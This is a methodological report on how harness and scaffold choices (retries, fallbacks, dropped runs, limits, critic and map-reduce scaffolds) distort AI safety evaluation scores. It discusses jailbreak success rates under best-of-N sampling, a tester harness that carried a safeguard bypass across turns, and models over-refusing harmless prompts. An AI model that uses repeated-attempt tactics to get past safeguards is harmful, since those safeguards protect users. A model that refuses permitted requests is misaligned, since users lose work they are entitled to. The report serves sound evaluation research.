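# How the software around a model changes the results of AI safety evaluations, and what clinical trial reporting offers as a remedy

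## What a safety evaluation consists of and what stands between the model and the score

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, whether it tends to, or whether the protections around it hold when someone tries to misuse it. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies and independent groups run their own. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the basic form, in which the tester gives the model an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. Most readers see the result as a percentage beside a model's name.

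On most current tests, the model could not reach that percentage without other software. A language model takes in and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to run a program but needs other software to run it. Early evaluations could nearly ignore that software because they asked the model a question and judged the answer. Today's models work through long tasks with tools, and according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), performance depends on the surrounding setup as well as the model.

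The harness is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, including prompts, tools, the control loop, memory, retries and limits. The scaffold is the part of the harness that organises the model's calls, such as a reasoning loop, a critic or the splitting of a task. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, grew out of a complaint that researchers at a large conference could not agree on what the two words mean. Many people, including Anthropic's engineers, treat them as synonyms. Anthropic uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the infrastructure that starts, records and grades the runs and adds up the results.

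### One test item, from prompt to score

Suppose the item comes from a cybersecurity evaluation. A server with a deliberate flaw holds a secret string, and the model passes if it submits the string.

Someone first writes the task text and decides what counts as a pass, and the two may not match. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the task is to write a script and the text doesn't name a file path, but the test checks only one location, a working script saved anywhere else fails. The model also receives a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the whole attempt. Whoever writes it decides whether to mention that the server is a legitimate target, how to describe the tools and how the model should submit its answer. These choices differ even between agents on the same leaderboard. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument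 Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined two agents on an airline customer-service benchmark, one with the airline's policy in its system prompt and one that had to open a file to read it.

The scaffold comes next. A common one, ReAct, is a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Others add a critic, or split the task among several model calls and merge the answers. Splitting can change the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran multiple-choice safety questions through a splitting scaffold called map-reduce and found that most of the worker calls received the question without its answer options. These calls answered an open-ended question, and a final call converted their answers back into a choice.

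For each model call, the evaluator also chooses the temperature (how much randomness goes into the output), the level of reasoning effort, the provider that serves the model, and whether the developer's safeguards stay on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers all of these choices in its guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Providers may serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can read at once) or at reduced numerical precision. The Network adds that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. So rerunning an evaluation with the same model, harness, tasks and settings can produce a different score.

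If the model replies with a command to probe the server, the harness has to recognise the command in the text, run it and return the result to the model. The model call can also fail because the service returns an error, the model refuses, or the model stops partway through its answer. Someone has written rules for when the code should then call the model again (a retry) and when it should use a substitute model, tool or default answer (a fallback).

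Long attempts also outgrow the context window, so the harness has to drop or condense earlier steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which shortens the history but keeps what the task still needs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the model's actions depend on the harness. Let *s*ₜ be the full state of the attempt at step *t*. The model draws its next action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution π(*a*ₜ | *c*(*s*ₜ)), where *c* is the harness's rule for building the text that the model reads. The model sees only *c*(*s*ₜ), not *s*ₜ itself. Two harnesses with different rules *c* therefore give the same model different problems at the same point in the same task.

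The attempt ends when the model submits something or reaches a limit on steps, tokens (the fragments of text that models process), time or money. The evaluator sets that limit and decides whether reaching it counts as a failure. A program then searches the final output for an answer. If it cannot extract one, the result is a parse failure, which the evaluator can count as wrong, leave out or send back to the model for another try.

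Next the grader applies the pass criterion. The grader may be code, another model working from a rubric, or a person. A simple comparison is enough to check for the secret string, but not to judge whether a reply gave dangerous advice. Even a correct grader can fail to run. The airline benchmark that Liu examined computes a score only when a conversation formally ends, and a general-purpose agent on a public leaderboard often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger the ending. Only 51% of its episodes were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. On the tasks that involve the airline's database, the agent appeared to trail a purpose-built rival by 13 points. When Liu graded the missing episodes under the benchmark's own rule, the pooled result was a tie.

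The last step is aggregation. Evaluators often run each item several times and have to choose how to combine the trials. An agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time (pass@3), and in all three about 42% of the time (pass^3). Both measures accurately describe the same agent, but pass@3 is more relevant to an attacker who needs one success, and pass^3 to a customer who needs reliability.

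### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The server item belongs to a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it deceives, flatters, takes risks or exceeds its instructions. A safeguard evaluation tests the protections. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Filters and blocking systems are examples.

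Capability and propensity are easier to distinguish in theory than in a score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, predicts that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will do worse on persuasion tasks. A reader who sees only the low score could conclude that the system lacks skill. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), risk assessments use capability tests to identify the hazard and propensity tests to help estimate how likely the model is to cause it.

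OpenAI bases deployment decisions partly on these results. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sorts severe risks into tiers and sets in advance the performance levels that would suggest a model may have reached a higher tier. It runs these evaluations before deployment, then weighs its safeguards against the risk. If too much risk remains, it does not deploy the model without further protections. In August 2026, a capability result left OpenAI unable to rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Evidence about propensity is mostly relevant to loss of control, and OpenAI describes most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory.

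A weak harness is a safety problem because it can lower a model's score, and a low score can help rule out a danger. OpenAI's framework treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound because scaffolds improve after the test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, including scaffolding and tools, to avoid underestimating a model.

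### Three claims and one retry

OpenAI's playbook ties the choice of harness to the claim that an evaluator wants to support, and distinguishes three.

- **Capability under strong elicitation.** Elicitation is the effort to draw out the strongest performance a system can give. The evaluator should use the best credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- **Controlled comparison.** To show that one system outperforms another, the evaluator keeps tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand.
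- **Safeguard robustness.** The evaluator mounts the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could afford.

In the server example, the model's first reply contains a malformed command, the harness calls the model again, and the second reply leads to the secret string. This retry is legitimate for a claim about capability, because a real attacker would try again, and OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. But if only one of two systems being compared gets the retry, the result is distorted, because part of the gap comes from the harness's retries. Applying the same retry rule to both systems makes the comparison fair under that rule, though the model that produces more malformed commands will still benefit more.

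When a filter blocks one request but lets a retry through, how the evaluation should treat the retry depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the safeguard resists a persistent attacker, the test should include retries because they are part of the attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts had a custom harness that carried a working bypass from turn to turn, even after blocks. OpenAI warns, however, that a tester with an unrealistically large budget overstates the danger. If the claim is about how often the filter stops a single request, a harness that retries automatically and keeps only the last reply discards the blocks the evaluator needs to count.

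Propensity, or what a model tends to do, fits none of the three claims, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how outside testers should evaluate it. The retry shows part of the difficulty, because a refusal that gets in the way of measuring capability may be the finding in a propensity test.

Using one standard harness for every model doesn't solve the problem either. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to keep scoring the same across models but lets them vary prompts and settings with the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do. Zhang and colleagues support comparisons under a locked harness, but they point out that any such harness contains design choices that favour some models over others, and they ask for disclosure in every case.

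### Scaffolding contamination

Scaffolding contamination occurs when the harness changes what a score measures and the evaluation report does not disclose the change. For example, if a harness allows up to three retries after a refusal, a report that gives the result simply as the model's success rate misleads readers about what was measured. The score is not contaminated if the report states that it includes those retries. A harness always affects a score, so an effect alone is not a fault. Failing to disclose a setting that does not change what the score measures is poor reporting, but it is not contamination.

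"Scaffolding contamination" is not yet a standard term, and it can mislead because "contamination" already has an established meaning in AI testing. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) give the traditional meaning, in which test data leaks into a model's training data and the model scores well on questions that should be new to it. They extend the word to agents that find the answers online during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer. In all these cases the model gets the answers, and its score is usually too high. Scaffolding contamination can raise or lower a score, and it can occur on a test that no model has ever seen, so keeping the questions secret does not prevent it. Liu calls the related faults in grading and logging code "instrument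 errors".

Some unsettled vocabulary is to be expected, because consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 notice for a draft guide.

### Reading the numbers

Whether a harness changed a score is partly a statistical question. Percentage points (pp) measure the difference between two percentages. A score that rises from 40% to 50% has risen by 10 pp, which is 25% of its starting value.

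A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. Small tests give wide intervals. On 50 independent tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 64%, so the test could not distinguish a harness effect of 5 percentage points from chance.

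This is why "we found no significant difference" is weak evidence that a harness does not matter; the study may just have been too small. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The researcher fixes a margin beforehand, within which a difference is too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Gringras set the margin at 2 pp, and the results show that the two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions. Across all models and benchmarks, the ReAct scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 pp. With more than 60,000 scored responses in the study, that effect was statistically distinguishable from zero but still small enough to count as equivalent. On a separate set of factual questions, changing the answer format moved scores by 1.0 pp. That difference was not distinguishable from zero, but Gringras could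 not establish equivalence either.

A margin or retry rule chosen after the results are in proves little. Preregistration, a practice familiar from clinical trials, means depositing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis with a time stamp before collecting the data. A protocol deviation is any departure from the design or procedures in the protocol.

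## How retries, fallbacks and discarded runs change a score: the arithmetic

### Retries

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability *r*. After each refusal the harness calls the model again, up to *k* calls in all, and keeps the first answer that isn't a refusal. It records a refusal only if all *k* calls end in one. If the calls are independent, that happens with probability *r*ᵏ, so the measured compliance rate is

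1 − *r*ᵏ

In an invented example with *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, the harness reports 1 − 0.512 = 48.8% compliance. With a single call it would report 20%. The higher figure is correct for a user who asks up to three times, but it overstates the model's compliance rate on a single request by almost 29 percentage points.

Best-of-*k* scoring, or pass@*k*, gives the same score as the retry rule if every non-refusal counts as a success. The scores differ when a model can answer without refusing and without doing harm, for instance by giving vague general advice. Let *r* be the probability that the model refuses on one call, and *h* the probability that it gives a harmful answer. The retry rule stops at the first non-refusal, so its harm rate is *h*(1 − *r*ᵏ)/(1 − *r*). Best-of-*k* counts a harmful answer on any of the *k* calls, so its harm rate is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ. With invented values of *r* = 0.6,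 *h* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, the harm rate is 10% for a single call, 19.6% for the retry rule and 27.1% for best-of-three.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison of two jailbreaks (methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) that mixed such rules. One jailbreak drew 392 answers per prompt, a scoring model picked the most promising, and the method succeeded on 89% of prompts. The other got one answer per prompt and succeeded on 31%. This gap can't show which jailbreak is better, because even if a single attempt works 1% of the time, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. A study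 of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for its best method on that model, though with a different judge.

The formula 1 − *r*ᵏ assumes that every call has the same chance of refusal, but in practice that chance varies by prompt. In an invented test of 100 prompts, the model always refuses 80 and always answers 20. The average refusal rate is still 80%, but the harness reports 20% however many times it retries. The average of *r*ᵏ across prompts is never smaller than the average *r* raised to the power *k*. Putting a test's overall refusal rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the rate the harness reports, provided that calls on the same prompt are independent.

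Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for the cases in between. They let the chance of success on one call vary from prompt to prompt according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of prompts with at least one success in *k* calls is then

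1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *k*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *k*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, average compliance on one call is again 20%, and three calls raise it to 32.8%. As *k* grows, the share of prompts that still hold out shrinks roughly as *k* to the power −α, so it shrinks slowly when the model refuses many prompts almost every time.

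Because this speed differs between attacks, retries can reverse their ranking. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than its rival with a single attempt, but a higher one by the 15th attempt.

Two studies give a partial picture of how much prompts differ in practice. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran harmful prompts with five random seeds per setting. Depending on the model, 5–12% of the prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature zero, and 12–24% did at temperature 1.0. The judge, not the model, caused some of the flips at temperature zero. The models consistently refused most of the prompts, so retries on a test like this would mainly affect a borderline minority. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature kept the single-attempt success rate near 20%, except at the highest settings, but increased the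 best-of-49 rate, because more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Calls on the same prompt can also depend on one another. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a standard agent that can submit several answers. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that the harness scores each submission and lets the model continue if it was wrong, so later attempts benefit from earlier ones. After a refusal, however, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to retry on a different model, because the same model usually refuses the request again. UK AISI still offers retries for refusals, on the grounds that they can succeed when a request is near a filter's decision boundary.

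Retries after crashes also raise scores when the crash has to do with the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and crashes with probability *c*, an agent allowed up to *k* attempts succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *c*ᵏ)/(1 − *c*). A hypothetical agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts, crashes on 40% and gives a wrong answer on the rest would score 46.8% with up to three attempts. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in the agent appears only on certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts and so more chances to succeed. It recommends checking afterwards whether retried samples scored differently from the rest.

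### Fallbacks

If a harness sends a random share *s* of prompts to a substitute model, perhaps because of outages, the expected score is the weighted average (1 − *s*)*A* + *sB*, where *A* is the intended model's score and *B* is the substitute's. In an invented test of 100 prompts, the intended model would comply with 20 of them, and the substitute would comply with 1 prompt in 30. If the harness reroutes 30 prompts at random, the intended model is expected to comply with 14 prompts and the substitute with 1, for a score of 15%.

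The result is much worse if a safety filter picks the 30 because of their dangerous content. Suppose that 15 of the 20 prompts the intended model would comply with are among them. The intended model then complies with the 5 that remain, the substitute with 1 of its 30, and the report shows 6%. The general formula for the error is

*s*(*a* − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the compliance rates of the intended model and the substitute on the rerouted prompts only. Here that is 0.3 × (50% − 3.3%) = 14 points. The models' average scores don't appear in it, so an evaluator who knows both averages still can't correct the result. That would take running the intended model on those 30 prompts with the filter off.

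All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Without its filter, the model complies with 20% of the prompts. With the filter on, users get compliant answers to 5% of the prompts if refusals are final, and 6% with the fallback. It would be wrong to report 6% as the intended model's compliance rate. If the test instead counted how many dangerous tasks were solved, the same error would make the intended model look less capable than it is.

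Fallbacks on Anthropic's API are always selective. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Developers can opt in to have the API run a declined request on another model, either the one Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal or one of up to three that the developer names. The API switches models only when a classifier declines a request, not after a rate limit or server error.

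Once a conversation has fallen back, the API also sends its later requests straight to the substitute for about an hour. In a long agent task, a small decline rate can therefore have a large effect. If the classifier declines each step with probability *d*, the intended model completes all *T* steps of a task with probability (1 − *d*)ᵀ. With an invented decline rate of 2% and 40 steps, that is 45%, so the substitute would do some of the work in more than half of the runs. If the classifier interrupts a streamed reply, the substitute continues from the text already sent, so a single answer can come from two models.

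Whether a tester encounters a fallback depends on how they access the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that switching is automatic in Claude's apps, while API customers have to opt in. A red-teamer who uses the app and a colleague who uses the API may therefore be testing different systems under the same model name.

### Lost and unreadable runs

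Some runs leave no usable outcome because of a service error or a parse failure. Let *m* be the share of missing outcomes and *p* the unsafe rate among the rest. The true unsafe rate is

(1 − *m*)*p* + *mq*

where *q* is the rate that the missing runs would have shown. Nobody observes *q*, but it lies between 0 and 1. The true rate therefore lies between (1 − *m*)*p*, which assumes that every missing run was safe, and (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*, which assumes that every one was unsafe. Dropping the missing runs gives *p*, which is right only if *q* = *p*.

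In a hypothetical test of 200 prompts, 20 runs are lost and 18 of the other 180 answers are unsafe. Dropping the lost runs gives an unsafe rate of 10%, counting them as safe gives 9%, and counting them as unsafe gives 19%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates always equals the share of runs lost, here 10 percentage points. Adding prompts doesn't narrow it if the same share goes missing, and an ordinary confidence interval on the observed runs doesn't account for it. When two models are compared, their ranges add up, so if each model loses 10% of its runs, the difference between their unsafe rates could fall anywhere in a 20-point range, even before sampling error is included.

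These bounds are pessimistic, and the handling of missing runs often barely changes a score. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian clinical policy, left 38 of 7,952 results unscored. Counting Claude Fable 5's unreadable replies as wrong would lower its score from 82.2% to 81.0%. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compared skipping unreadable answers with replacing them with random ones. Every model's average score changed by less than 0.5 points, but only 9 of the 240 runs had more than 5% unreadable answers.

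When more data is missing, the choice of how to count it can dominate the result. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own weak areas, lost 28% of the outcomes in one set of experiments to API failures. Its main finding, a drop in models' failure rate between two conditions, was 72.9% with the missing cases excluded and 55.5% with them counted as incorrect. Under a moderate assumption about how the missing cases might differ, the drop could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%. Reweighting the data to correct for the features of the missing cases gave 72.9% again, but this method can correct only for recorded features.

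Dropping lost runs can bias a score because they are rarely a random sample. Weak models break the required format more often. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to read 47.4% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only 6.0% of the answers from the 70-billion-parameter version. One very small model produced unreadable answers more than 90% of the time on several tests. Size doesn't explain all of the variation. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's yes/no judgments, 22.3% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 were unreadable, against 0.05% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The unreadable share also varied with the experimental condition, from 6.29% to 9.71%, so dropping those answers could itself have produced part of a difference between conditions. One of the study's checks fills in the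 missing answers in whichever direction most weakens its finding.

In safety tests, a refusal can also look like a technical fault. According to Anthropic, refusals on its API can arrive with a special stop reason, as an error with code 400, or as ordinary text. A harness that treats all 400 errors as faults and drops or repeats those runs will leave out some of the refusals the test is meant to count.

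Researchers don't agree on how to score missing answers, because the cautious choice depends on the test. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing items as incorrect so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. *QuickScope* (2026) counts time-outs and unreadable answers as correct. It searches for questions that models find hard, and would otherwise waste effort on questions that merely break the parser. Counting failures as incorrect lowers the score, which is strict in a licensing exam but lenient in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a lower score makes the model look safer.

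### Limits, continuation messages and default answers

When a run reaches a limit, Inspect ends it early but doesn't count this as an error. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that the scorer grades whatever exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect. The score then measures the share of tasks the model finishes within the limit, which depends on more than the model. Suppose ten tasks take a model 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 22 minutes. With a 15-minute limit, it completes six. If the provider is busy and every task spends another 4 minutes waiting, it completes four, and the score falls from 60% to 40%. Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which excludes most waiting, but UK AISI advises setting a clock limit as well because the working-time count can miss some of the work.

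A limit on output length can change a score by cutting off a reply before its final answer. On a knowledge test, the parser then finds no answer to read. On a test of harmful requests, the reply may be scored as safe because it ended before the dangerous part. Inspect's standard agent stops by default when a conversation fills the context window, but an evaluator can set it to trim about 30% of the conversation and continue. UK AISI notes that this trimming can keep a conversation below its message limit, so turning it on can unintentionally stop that limit from taking effect.

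Some harnesses also prompt a model to continue when it pauses. If a reply contains no tool call, Inspect's standard agent adds a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." UK AISI describes such pauses as typically an oversight, and the reminder makes sense in a capability test. In a propensity test, however, a model that stops to object or ask permission gets the same message, and if it then complies, the final result records compliance. This is effectively a retry, although 1 − *r*ᵏ no longer applies exactly because the model can read its own earlier objection.

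Finally, some scoring code fills gaps with a default answer. If the default counts as a success with probability *d*, the measured rate is (1 − *m*)*p* + *md*. On an invented four-option test with 20% unreadable answers and 60% accuracy on the rest, the score is 48% if unreadable answers count as wrong, 60% if the evaluator drops them, and 53% if the code always fills in option A and A is correct on a quarter of those questions. In a safety test whose grader defaults to "safe", *d* is zero for the unsafe rate, so the report presents the lowest possible unsafe rate, given the missing results, as if it had been measured.

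### Defaults and logs in evaluation software

UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes how the software handles each kind of failure by default. *Options* lists the default settings, *Fallbacks* covers refusals and substitute models, *Scoring Policy* explains which outcomes count, and *Log Files* describes the records.

| Event | Default response | Effect on the score | What reaches the log |
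|---|---|---|---|
| API call fails | Retry without limit | None, unless a time limit runs out | The raw failed call |
| Sample hits an error | Stop the whole evaluation, with no retry | No score for that sample | The error, plus earlier ones if the evaluator turned retries on |
| Safety classifier refuses | Treat it as ordinary output; the standard agent stops | Usually zero | The stop reason; a warning only if the evaluator asks for one |
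| Fallback model | Off | If on, mixes two models | Both models' names and a count per sample |
| Model's answer has the wrong format | Mark it incorrect | Stays in the denominator | A reason code |
| Grader model's verdict is unreadable | Leave the sample unscored, with no retry | Leaves the denominator | A reason code and a count of unscored samples |

UK AISI gives an example with four samples. One is correct, one is incorrect, one hits an error during scoring, and the grader's verdict on the last is unreadable. If the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors, it reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the first two samples. Counting both missing outcomes as incorrect would give 25%, and counting both as correct would give 75%. If the third sample had failed while the model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to score such samples on their partial results, accuracy could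 have been one in three.

The default for refusals matters most in safety work. UK AISI says that a refusal scored as zero is indistinguishable from a failure at the task. Evaluators can make Inspect raise an error instead, but they also have to change the error settings, or the first refusal ends the evaluation. OpenAI asks that reports state how many samples were compromised by refusals. Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning, so the same configuration file can test a model and its fallback through one provider but the model alone through another.

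Several settings can make a run look more complete than it is. For example, an evaluator can tolerate errors in up to 10% of samples, which allows a worst-case range of up to 10 points. UK AISI advises checking that a log's status is "success" before analysing it, but a run will always get that status if the evaluator chooses to score failed samples and never stop for errors.

UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* says that Inspect averages repeated trials of a sample by default, but the evaluator can choose the best one instead. In the first example, that choice would raise the expected score from 20% to 48.8% with the same three sets of answers. Repeated trials can also hide missing scores. If one trial is correct and another is unscored, the average is a full mark and the summary counts no unscored samples. The missing score appears only in the records of individual trials.

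Anthropic returns a classifier refusal as a successful response, so a monitor that checks only for error codes will miss it. After a fallback, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, and a marker in the content shows where the switch happened. Later turns that go straight to the substitute model have no marker. Only the model name and the usage record show the change on those turns, and a harness that saves only the text loses both.

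Other software makes it easy to leave failures out of the record. LangChain, the company behind the LangSmith evaluation platform, publishes instructions for handling temporary failures, such as those caused by rate limits, in large test sets. The first step turns off logging for runs that end in an error. The second finds the examples without a successful result, reruns them and adds the new results to the same experiment. The finished experiment can then have a result for every example and no record of the failed first runs.

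## A controlled experiment on safety benchmarks: the same questions through four setups

Developers usually measure traits such as bias and truthfulness by sending a model one question at a time and scoring its reply, even when customers will run the model inside an agent. Gringras tested whether those scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The October 2026 version of the study compares 60,112 scored answers from six models, each given the same questions in four setups.

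The idea for the experiment came from an exercise in late 2024, which Gringras describes in the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026). Official testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results, which they traced to how they parsed the answers and how many tokens they allowed. Gringras, a medical doctor, writes that if three laboratories disagreed like this about one blood sample, there would be an investigation.

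### The questions and the setups

The experiment tested the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each of the four benchmarks has its own definition of a safe answer.

- BBQ tests for social bias with 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages. Some passages contain the answer. Others don't, and the safe choice is then "unknown" rather than a guess from a stereotype.
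- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The safe answer is the true one.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 prompts. A model should refuse the 125 harmful ones and answer the 375 harmless ones.
- The sycophancy set has 500 opinion questions from users who reveal their own views. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply go along with the user.

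A program scored the three multiple-choice sets by reading the chosen letter, and it counted unreadable answers as unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash judged each reply to the refusal prompts after software had removed traces of the scaffold.

In the direct setup, the model receives the benchmark's instructions and the question with its options, and replies once.

The ReAct setup runs the same material through a loop of reasoning and tool use, for up to five rounds. Its tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt's text. The loop continues only if the model calls a tool, which it did in about 24% of the records that track tool calls. Most ReAct answers therefore came from a single model call with longer instructions.

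In the critic setup, the model answers first. A second call to the same model reviews the answer, with instructions to look for anything unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false. The model can then revise its answer once.

In map-reduce delegation, one call splits the task into sub-questions. Separate worker calls each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call, the reducer, receives the workers' answers, the original question and its options, and chooses an option.

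### Results by scaffold, benchmark and model

The table gives the share of safe answers in the direct setup, then the change under each scaffold in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
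| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Averaged over all the questions, the critic and ReAct each lowered the score by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point equivalence margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. This drop remained in all 18 variants of the analysis, which left out a benchmark, a model or the unreadable answers.

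The two small averages depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks. The critic's average of −0.8 combines a loss of 7.6 points on BBQ, which measures bias, with a gain of 4.1 on TruthfulQA, so a developer who cares mainly about bias could not treat the critic as harmless. Only 4 of the 12 benchmark-level effects in the table count as equivalent to no change.

It is less clear that the critic made the models more biased. On BBQ passages that leave the answer open, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The loss came from passages that do contain the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, possibly because a model told to watch for bias becomes reluctant to name anyone, even when the passage gives the answer.

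A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Gringras built chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they asked the model to review its answer for bias. Compared with a direct answer, the most insistent wording lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. The share of "unknown" answers to passages that contain the answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. A neutral chain of the same length changed BBQ scores by no more than 4 points. When the instructions asked about misconceptions instead, TruthfulQA scores rose in every model. Gringras attributes the changes to the wording rather than the length of the chain. This conclusion fits the BBQ results better than the TruthfulQA results, where even the neutral chain raised Llama 4's score by 10 points.

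The gain under map-reduce on the refusal prompts is also ambiguous. Three quarters of those prompts are harmless, so a model can improve its score just by refusing less often. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless prompts in the direct setup and 37.1% under map-reduce. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful prompts under map-reduce, 83.2% compared with 94.4% in the direct setup.

Models differed just as much. Across the benchmarks, map-reduce lowered scores by about 15 points for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek and by 6 to 7 for GPT-5.2 and Mistral, while Llama 4 and Gemini gained slightly. On sycophancy, for which there are no usable Gemini records, safe answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 (16.8 points) and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4 (18.8 points), changes that nearly cancel in the average.

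Gringras found a possible reason in the sub-questions. Some of them repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions, so the workers saw what the user wanted to hear. When that happened, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, against 60.3% otherwise. Opus 4.6 repeated such details for about half the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter. But this is a correlation from an unplanned analysis, and DeepSeek repeated such details most often yet lost only 4.2 points.

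Many individual answers can also change even when the average barely changes. As a control, Gringras ran 500 factual questions about AI, with no safety content, through the same setups. Map-reduce changed the average by only 0.8 points, yet 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The study compares one answer per model, question and setup, so it can't distinguish switches caused by the scaffold from those that a plain rerun would produce.

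### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Gringras logged what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs on three models. The answer options reached the splitting call in 75 runs. They reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers.

A BBQ question might offer the options "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". A worker that never receives the options answers in its own words, and it may be answering a narrower question than the original. The reducer receives the options, but it also receives several answers that workers wrote without them.

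To test this explanation, Gringras added the options back to every worker's prompt and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers in the direct setup, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered nothing, giving 143 safe answers with or without the options, against 158 in the direct setup. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The repaired prompts also told workers to take the options into account, so part of the recovery could come from that instruction.

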